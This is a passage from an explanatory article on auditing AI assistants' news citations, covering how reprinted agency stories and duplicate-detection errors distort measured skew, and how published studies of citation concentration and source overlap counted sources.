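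The usual alternative, the outcome test, uses what happened after the decisions. If borrowers from one group repay more often, the bank may have demanded more from them. This test can also mislead. In one of Gaebler and Goel's invented examples, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, because more people in the first group are well above the cut-off.

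Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two tests must be right if a condition holds: roughly, that good and bad risks are equally hard to tell apart in both groups. Under that condition, if both tests indicate discrimination, there is discrimination. An auditor could try something similar by checking how well the cited pages support the answers. If the assistant cites local papers less often, and the local pages it does cite support its answers better than the national ones do, it may be applying a higher standard to local papers. But Gaebler and Goel checked their condition on data from lending, education and criminal justice, and it may not hold for news pages.

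Copies let an auditor test more directly whether an assistant favors certain sites, because the text is nearly the same and only the site differs. Three of the twelve agency pages in the example are on national sites. If an assistant chose among the copies at random, a quarter of its links to the story would lead to national sites. If the figure were 80% over many stories, the quality of the reporting couldn't explain it. The auditor should therefore keep the list of sites in each cluster after collapsing.

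Paywalls, blocked crawlers and search rankings could still explain such a preference. *CITECHOICE* (2026) removes these differences by giving saved snapshots of the sources directly to the answering model, which may cite nothing else and isn't told that anyone is comparing the documents. An auditor could do the same with copies of one agency story, changing only the outlet's name on each. A consistent preference would then be strong evidence that the model responds to the outlet itself.

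### How detection errors change the result

The calculations so far assume that the auditor finds every copy and merges nothing else. If the detector misses one of the agency copies in the heater baseline, the auditor counts six sources instead of five. Two of them are the agency's story, so the agency's share of the collapsed baseline rises from 20% to 33%. If the detector misses four copies, the agency has five of nine entries, or 56%, close to its 60% before collapsing.

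Missing at least one copy is likely even with a good detector. At the 92% recall that *Copies Are Not Confirmations* measured on edited reprints, the chance of detecting all ten copies of a story is 0.92¹⁰, or 0.43. The chance of missing at least one is therefore

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57.

In the paper's simulated news stream, one rule accepted a claim as soon as two clusters contained it. The rule accepted 57% of the false claims, which had ten copies each, because a single missed copy was enough to form a second cluster. It accepted only 50% of the true claims, since the other half had one origin.

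Collapsing is less reliable for stories with more copies, which are also the ones that most need it. With 40 copies, the detector would miss about three on average, and the chance of missing at least one is 96%.

The next table applies the same 8% miss rate to the heater baseline, where the agency story has one original page and eleven copies. The table leaves out less informative rows.

| Copies missed | Chance | Agency's true share | One's distance | Two's distance |
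|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 38% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.33 or 0.50 |
| 2 | 17% | 43% | 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.67 |

One still cites every origin once, but each missed copy looks like a separate source that One did not cite. With *m* missed copies, the baseline has 5 + *m* apparent sources and One cites five of them, so One's distance is *m*/(5 + *m*).

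Two's distance depends on which copies the detector missed. If Two cited the missed copies, it appears to cite more sources than it does, which lowers its distance. If the detector misses two copies that Two cited, both assistants have a distance of 0.29, and the audit can no longer distinguish them.

The chances in the table, like the simulation, assume that each miss is independent of the others. Real misses probably come in groups. The detector may miss all four copies if four sister papers put the same long introduction above the agency story, or if four sites use a language model to reword it. The outcome in the last row is therefore more likely in practice than the 0.8% shown.

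In this example, a false match can hide a real skew, whereas missed copies make citations look skewed when they aren't. Suppose the detector merges the local paper's investigation with the agency's story because both pages contain the same long statement from the fire service. The baseline then has four origins with 25% each, and the local paper isn't one of them. An assistant that cited those four once each should have a distance of 0.20, but the auditor would calculate 0 and find no neglect of local reporting.

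Both errors can occur together without changing the number of sources. If the detector misses one agency copy and also loses the local paper, the auditor still counts the correct five, but two of them are the agency's story and none is the local paper's. This may be why one simulation in *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (2017), a paper on merging duplicate records in databases, estimated the size of a population accurately even with only a small proportion of the records assigned to the right person. Audits that report shares for named sources or categories have less protection, because errors in different shares don't cancel out.

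Statisticians who merge databases have methods for carrying this uncertainty into the final result. Steorts, Tancredi and Liseo (2018), in *Generalized Bayesian Record Linkage and Regression with Exact Error Propagation*, estimate the links between records and the quantity of interest in a single model. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes a simpler two-step approach called linkage-averaging, in which the analyst repeats the final calculation for many plausible groupings of the records and averages the results.

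An auditor can at least simulate the errors. With the 8% miss rate from the table, the agency's average share rises from 20% to 30%, and One's average distance rises from 0 to 0.13. If a real audit of similar lists found a distance of about 0.13 after collapsing, missed copies could account for all of it.

### Reporting the result

Whether citations look skewed can depend on the unit of counting and the duplicate detector, so an audit should show how much the result changes with each. The auditor can calculate each skew by page and by origin, and by outlet or owner where relevant, then repeat the calculations at several similarity thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A skew that keeps the same direction throughout is much more convincing than a single figure. If the direction changes, the auditor should report both results and explain what each one measures.

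Comparing the thresholds reveals only part of the problem, because the detector can miss a reworded copy at all of them. The auditor also needs a sample of pairs labelled by hand, ideally by two people working separately. The sample should include both pairs that the detector linked and unlinked pairs about the same event, where missed copies are most likely. The labels give error rates for this baseline, which the auditor can use in the simulation. Separate rates for each category under audit are useful. If local papers add more of their own text to agency stories than national papers do, the detector will miss more local copies and exaggerate the local share of the baseline.

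The largest clusters are worth checking separately, because one mistake there affects many pages. In the search evaluation that Craswell and colleagues describe, the organisers copied each passage's rating to all its near-duplicates. For one query, this raised the number of highly relevant passages from 4 to 42,396, almost all of them from a single cluster. A mistake in rating the one passage judged in that cluster would have produced more than 42,000 wrong ratings.

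Chance can also produce a large distance, especially when answers have few citations. The total variation distance has the same formula as the dissimilarity index, which researchers use to measure residential segregation. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (2009) argues that the value of such an index may mean little until it is compared with the value under random allocation. The auditor can make this comparison by randomly drawing as many pages from each question's baseline as the assistant cited and calculating the distance for the random set.

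For the heater question, random sets of five pages have an average distance of 0.26 by page, and 14% of them reach One's 0.40 or more. This question alone is far too little evidence to show that One is skewed by page. By origin, random sets average 0.47 because they usually contain several agency copies. Two's 0.40 is slightly lower, so Two did no worse than five search results picked at random. One did much better, citing all five origins, which only 0.6% of random sets contain.

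Chance matters less over many questions, but citations in the same answer aren't independent. An assistant that finds one copy of an agency story is likely to find others. With five citations per answer and a correlation of 0.5 between them, each answer carries about as much information as 1.7 independent citations, so 5,000 citations from 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 1,667 independent ones.

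Resampling by question accounts for this. The auditor draws 1,000 questions at random from an audit of 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps each question's citations and baseline pages together. The auditor recalculates the skew, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026) used the same principle to check how consistently AI readers had labelled a set of documents. The agreement score was 0.952 out of 1, but resampling whole clusters of sources gave a range from 0.832 to 1.000. If several questions concern the same event, the auditor should keep those together too, since one agency story may fill the results for all of them.

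This range reflects only the choice of questions. It doesn't cover missed copies, which would recur in every resample, so the auditor should report the simulated detection errors next to it. It also can't show that a total variation distance differs from zero, because the distance can't be negative and chance pushes it upwards. The distance for random sets is a better comparison than zero.

With these results, the auditor can report separately on which sites One links to and whose reporting it cites. If One behaved the same way on a large set of similar questions, the audit could report that One links to local papers' sites less than half as often as the search does, but cites the papers' own reporting as often as the search returns it.

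## Published comparisons and what they counted as a source

Researchers who test search engines measured the effect of copies long before AI assistants began citing pages. Auditors of AI citations have mostly counted URLs, sites or owners, which leaves copies in their figures. Their methods and numbers still give some idea of how much copying could have changed each result.

### Duplicates in search evaluation

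The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US government's standards institute, gives research groups the same collection of pages and search topics. Each group submits a ranked list of results for each topic, and these lists together are called a run. Judges decide which pages are relevant, and the organisers score the runs.

In *Redundant documents and search effectiveness*, Bernstein and Zobel (2005) looked for copies in two TREC collections of US government web pages. They used document fingerprinting, a relative of the shingle methods, and confirmed in a user study that the matched pages were equivalent in content. In the runs for one TREC task in 2004, 16.6% of relevant pages were redundant, giving the reader nothing new.

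In *The Effect of Content-Equivalent Near-Duplicates on the Evaluation of Search Engines* (2020), Fröbe, Bittner and colleagues repeated the study and extended it to all of TREC's Terabyte, Web and Core tasks. They found that ignoring duplicates inflates scores and penalises systems that filter them out. In the worst cases, such a system lost between 8 and 53 places in the ranking, depending on the task.

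The penalty arises because the judges mark every copy of a relevant page as relevant. Suppose a topic has four relevant pages, three of them copies of each other. One system puts all three copies in its top five and misses the fourth page. Another has one copy and the fourth page in its top five. The first system scores higher, with three relevant results to the second's two. If repeats aren't counted, the first has only one and the second still has two, so the second scores higher.

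Assistant One in the heater example was in the same position as the second system. But the sizes of these effects don't carry over to citation audits. The 16.6% comes from government pages, where copying probably works differently than it does in news, and fingerprinting misses reworded copies. The loss in rank depends on how many runs competed and how close their scores were, and an audit of five assistants has only five ranks.

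In the 2022 evaluation that Craswell and colleagues described, removing copies hardly changed the order of the systems, but the organisers removed them from every group's results. Fröbe and colleagues measured the penalty for a system that filters copies when the scoring doesn't, so the two results need not conflict. Citation audits are more like the second case, since some assistants may collapse copies before citing sources and others may not.

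### AI citations compared with news traffic

Carragher and Carley's study of media concentration, published in October 2026, is unusual because it gives its main result for both outlets and owners. They matched 9,761 news sites to owners using lists of media companies and their outlets from Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata. They got traffic estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb and citation counts from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data. Ahrefs puts questions from Google's "People also ask" boxes to AI systems and records how many answers cite each site.

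For each country and system, they divided the Herfindahl index of citations by that of traffic to the same outlets. A result of 1 would mean that citations were as concentrated as visits. The table gives the result for the median country.

| AI system | Ratio by outlet (76 countries) | Ratio by owner (up to 54 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
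| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

The study's headline figures, 1.57 and 1.38, are the averages of the two columns. The researchers calculated each system's index separately before averaging, because pooling the citations would have hidden some of the concentration. If one assistant cited only the BBC and another only Sky News, each would score the maximum of 10,000, but their pooled citations would score 5,000.

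The outlet the assistants cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The median correlation between two assistants' rankings of outlets was 0.65, compared with the roughly 0.26 expected if traffic were all the rankings had in common.

Grouping outlets by owner lowered the average ratio but widened the gap between the two indices. A hypothetical example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a country has five outlets, each with 20% of the visits. An assistant gives one outlet 40% of its citations and each of the others 15%. One company owns the favoured outlet and one other, a second company owns two more, and the fifth is independent.

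| Unit | Traffic index | Citation index | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Owner | 3,600 | 4,150 | 1.15 | 550 |

Merging two outlets adds twice the product of their shares to the index. The two mergers add 1,600 points to the traffic index and 1,650 to the citation index, so the gap grows by 50. But both indices are now much larger, so the gap is a smaller fraction of them. Reporting only the ratio would suggest that ownership explains part of the concentration, while reporting only the gap would suggest that ownership makes it worse.

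The two headline figures also come from different samples, since only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites have a known owner. In a supplementary analysis with 70 countries at each level, Carragher and Carley found a ratio of 1.68 and a gap of 537 points by outlet, and a ratio of 1.38 and a gap of 713 points by owner. The pattern is the same, so the number of countries is unlikely to be the cause, but the missing owners could be part of it.

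A more basic mismatch is that Ahrefs' questions are mostly in English, while the traffic is in every language. Outlets that publish for English readers make up 27% of the cited sites and have 40% of the traffic, but receive 62% of the citations. When the researchers kept only those outlets, the ratio by outlet was 1.51, and citations were more concentrated than traffic in 14 of 16 countries. The main finding therefore holds, at least for English-language news.

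### Owners, states and agencies

Knowing who owns an outlet does not establish where its articles originated, and Carragher and Carley describe no step for detecting agency copy or syndicated articles. This isn't a mistake, since they set out to measure media power, but it limits what their figures can show about evidence.

They came closer to merging by origin with state media. They used the State Media Monitor, a hand-compiled census, to identify 298 state-controlled sites, and counted all such outlets in a country as one entity. Counting them separately would have made markets look more competitive than they are. Two state outlets that each have 20% of the traffic add a total of 800 points to the index if counted separately and 1,600 if merged.

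For some claims, merging state outlets also gives the right count of origins. When Sputnik and TASS both repeat a statement from Russia's defence ministry, for example, readers get only the ministry's account. But a state broadcaster's reporters can also gather information that the state news agency lacks, and merging the two hides that.

The state grouping matters most for the study's finding about language. The researchers used AI Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions, about 40% of them not in English. They looked at 2,961 citations across 16 countries, all from cases where the user asked in the national language and the assistant cited the country's own outlets. Assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic.

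The interpretation depends on the baseline. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the citations that their traffic predicted, while the matched commercial outlets received only 0.61 times theirs. So the assistants didn't favour state media relative to its traffic, but they under-cited large commercial outlets. Most of the evidence comes from Russia and China, which account for 391 of the citations to state-controlled outlets. The other eight countries that the researchers list account for 35.

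Copying could make these figures too low. If a commercial site in Moscow reprints a TASS story, a link to the reprint counts as commercial even though a state agency did the reporting. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the Arena data.

The effect of agency copy on the main result is harder to predict. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency's own site and nine newspapers each get 10% of a country's visits, and 30% of the newspapers' visits are to agency stories. An assistant gives 28% of its citations to the agency's site and 8% to each newspaper.

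| How the auditor counts | Traffic index | Citation index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By outlet | 1,000 | 1,360 | 1.36 |
| By origin, if no cited newspaper page is agency copy | 1,810 | 1,360 | 0.75 |
| By origin, if 30% of cited newspaper pages are agency copy | 1,810 | 2,742 | 1.52 |

In the middle row, the assistant cites the agency for agency stories and newspapers for their own work. Readers get the agency's stories from many outlets, so collapsing the copies makes their visits more concentrated than the assistant's citations, which reverses the finding. In the last row, the assistant's newspaper links contain as much agency copy as readers' visits do, and the citations look even more concentrated than they did before collapsing.

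To tell which row applies, an auditor needs to know which pages the assistant cited and which pages people read. SimilarWeb's estimates are totals for whole sites, so a traffic baseline built from them can be regrouped by site owner but not by where the content originated.

Carragher and Carley estimate that ownership concentration in the United States would rise by 33.3% if Google's AI Overviews handled all search traffic to news and visits followed citations, compared with 9.9% for the Paramount merger. They stress that nobody yet knows whether visits will follow citations. The comparison also covers only who owns the sites that people visit, so even if it is right, the number of separate accounts that readers see could rise or fall.

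### Latin American news

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to a standard retrieval baseline. The researchers put the same questions to three search engines and four language models with web search, and kept the first ten results from each search engine. They sent 49,207 requests about 1,901 events in nine countries.

The events came from GDELT, a database that groups worldwide news coverage into events. For each country, the researchers took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned events from one month in spring 2025, excluding any with fewer than five mentions. They removed events that weren't about the country. A language model wrote a question about each remaining event, and the researchers varied the language of the question and the location of the user. A local user asks from the country in its own language, and a foreign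 user asks from the United States in English.

To measure diversity, they compared the outlets in different responses. For two responses *i* and *j* with sets of outlets *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ, they calculated

|*S*ᵢ ∩ *S*ⱼ| / (|*S*ᵢ| × |*S*ⱼ|).

The effective number of outlets is one divided by the average chance, over all pairs of responses, that an outlet picked at random from one response is the same as an outlet picked at random from the other. If two responses have four and five outlets and share one, that chance is 1/20. Unlike the usual effective number of sources, this measure ignores repeats within a response, so three links to one newspaper count as one.

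The table gives the figures for questions about the same country.

| System | Local user | Foreign user |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 |

For foreign users, every model drew on far fewer outlets than every search engine. For local users, Claude and Grok look more diverse than Google but less diverse than Bing, so the result depends on which search engine is the baseline. These figures don't all cover the same countries, because Bing's results weren't available for Brazil and Claude's search wasn't available everywhere.

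The other main result is that the models gave local users a smaller share of domestic news outlets than the search engines did. On average, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned to these users were from the country in question. The models' shares were lower by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 for Claude, 9.5 for Grok and 11.6 for Perplexity. Results for other users were mixed. Tourists, who ask in English from inside the country, got a larger domestic share from GPT-4o mini than from the search engines.

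These systems were old by the time the study appeared. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and the other models from early 2025 or before, and two of the four are small, cheap versions. The counts are also not strictly comparable across models. For three models, the researchers counted every page the system retrieved, whether or not the answer cited it. OpenAI didn't provide that list, so for GPT-4o mini they counted only the cited pages. That model's figures may be low partly because it didn't cite every page it retrieved.

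### How agency copy could affect the Latin American results

Kerche and colleagues label each outlet by its site and describe no treatment of copies. Agency stories were present when they chose their events. Three of the eight sample questions in their appendix concern events for which GDELT listed AP or Reuters among the organisations involved, and for two of these it also listed people who appear to be the reporters. One question is whether the Associated Press is covering a judge's ruling on Venezuelans. The agency was probably in the data because it wrote the story, and the language model treated the credit as part of the news. A question like that steers any search towards the agency's own site.

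Choosing events by number of mentions may add to this, because it favours widely reprinted stories, as Bridgman and Owen's rule did. The minimum of five mentions could also exclude an investigation that nobody followed up. The researchers also took the least-mentioned events above that minimum, which limited the problem but didn't remove it.

How much copying would it take to change the results? The next two calculations are rough, and their percentages are assumptions.

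Google's figure for the foreign user is 79.9 effective outlets. If 10% of the outlets in a typical response carried one agency's story and the rest carried their own reporting, two outlets picked at random would match whenever both carried the agency's story, which would happen 1% of the time, and would otherwise match about as often as before. The effective number counted by origin would then fall to about 50. If 28% carried the agency's story, it would fall to 11.8, the same as GPT-4o mini's figure by outlet. This measure of diversity is very sensitive to copying because a source that appears in many responses lowers it substantially, even if its share of each response is modest.

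GPT-4o mini's figure would also fall if its links included agency copy on other sites. The gap would close only if the model linked to the agency's site while Google returned its clients' sites. This is possible, since Zhang and colleagues found earlier that ChatGPT cited Reuters and AP more often than search engines returned them, but their finding doesn't show that it happened in Latin America.

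The domestic share has the same weakness as the local-press share in the heater example. A Reuters story counts as domestic on a Peruvian newspaper's page but as foreign on Reuters' own site.

If 28% of the domestic pages in the search results were foreign agencies' stories, and none of Perplexity's were, counting by origin would lower the search engines' share from 41.3% to 29.7% and eliminate the largest of the four gaps, 11.6 points. The smallest gap, GPT-4o mini's 3.6 points, is fragile because 9% would be enough to eliminate it under the same assumption. If both sides contained the same proportion of agency copy, the gaps would shrink but not disappear. If the models' domestic pages contained more of it than the search engines' did, the true gaps could be wider than the study reports.

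Kerche and colleagues also worry that domestic outlets will lose visitors, and with them subscriptions and advertising. The outlet is the right unit for that argument, so copying doesn't weaken it. But copying does matter for the claim that users see fewer local perspectives, because a Reuters story republished on a Peruvian site doesn't offer a local perspective.

### Overlap by address and by site

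Some researchers count how many sources the two lists share. Grossman and colleagues did this for 7,439 questions where Google Search, AI Overviews and the Gemini model all returned sources. They matched pages by full URL.

| Pair of systems | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

Each list had about nine pages on average, so a similarity of 0.18 means roughly three pages appeared in both. The overlap was highest for debate questions, at 0.24 between AI Overviews and Google Search, and lowest for shopping keywords, at 0.08. Repeated runs of one system agreed far more often, so random variation can't explain such low figures.

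Matching pages by address counts two copies of one story as a disagreement. Suppose two lists of nine pages have three pages in common, out of 15 distinct addresses, for a similarity of 0.20. Two more pages in each list are copies of the same two agency stories, published on different sites. If pages are matched by origin instead, the lists share five of 13 sources, and the similarity rises to 0.38.

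Copies can also make two lists look more alike than they are. If the three shared pages all carry the same agency story, and the other pages have nothing in common, the lists share only one origin out of 13, and their similarity is 0.08 instead of 0.20. The published averages could be wrong in either direction, although copies on different sites seem the more likely problem when so few addresses match.

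In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched sources by registrable domain, the part of a site name that its owner registers, such as example.com. They asked four AI systems 1,000 questions that called for rankings, such as the ten most reliable smartphones, and compared the cited sites with those in Google's top ten results. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. For more than half of the questions, GPT-4o cited none of the sites in Google's top ten.

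Matching by site is looser than matching by page address, because two different articles on one site count as agreement. The same syndicated article on two sites still counts as disagreement. A low overlap by site therefore shows that an assistant sends readers to different sites than a search engine does, but not how much the information differs. Consumer rankings probably contain less agency copy than news does, but publishers also license product reviews to each other, and the study gives no figure for that.

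In a test on consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues sorted cited sites into company-owned sites, social media, and independent media and review sites, which marketers call "earned" media. Independent sites made up 65% of Claude's sources and 41% of Google's. This method counts a company's press release on a newspaper's site as independent, although the company wrote it. Sorting pages by who wrote the text would move these press releases into the company-owned group for both Google and the AI assistants.

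The median page that Claude cited about consumer electronics was 62 days old, compared with 130 days for Google. The researchers removed duplicate URLs from each system's list before calculating these medians, which is one of the few deduplication steps in any of these audits. But this only removes repeated links to the same page. A newspaper that reprints a review three months later may give its page a new date, so a list with many reprints can look more recent than the reporting in it.

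Measuring overlap requires two lists, but some studies draw their findings from citations alone. Yang's 2025 study of about 366,000 citations, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, reported a liberal bias this way. Its figure for left-leaning and centre outlets is their share of citations, which does not by itself establish a skew. An auditor would need the same share for a set of search results before saying whether the assistants or the available news produced it.

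### Collapsing the published data

None of these comparisons merges copies by origin in both the citations and the baseline. Carragher and Carley merge sister outlets, Kerche and colleagues merge repeated outlets within a response, and the overlap studies merge only identical addresses or sites. Mobius and colleagues come closest to merging by content, but their blocks also combine independent reports.

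Some existing data could support a better test. Kerche and colleagues collected about 402,000 links, of which about 215,000 led to news sites, and have released a dataset. Comparing every pair of 215,000 pages would take about 23 billion comparisons, or six to seven hours at a million per second. The real number would be smaller because many links repeat the same address. Recovering the text would be harder, because some pages will have changed or vanished since 2025.

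Shingles also can't match an agency story in Spanish on a Mexican site with its English version on an American one. An auditor would have to match them by names, numbers and agency credits, or translate everything first. Otherwise, collapsing would merge only copies in the same language. The collapsed figures would then understate copying most where local and foreign outlets carry the same report, and the study was designed to compare those outlets.
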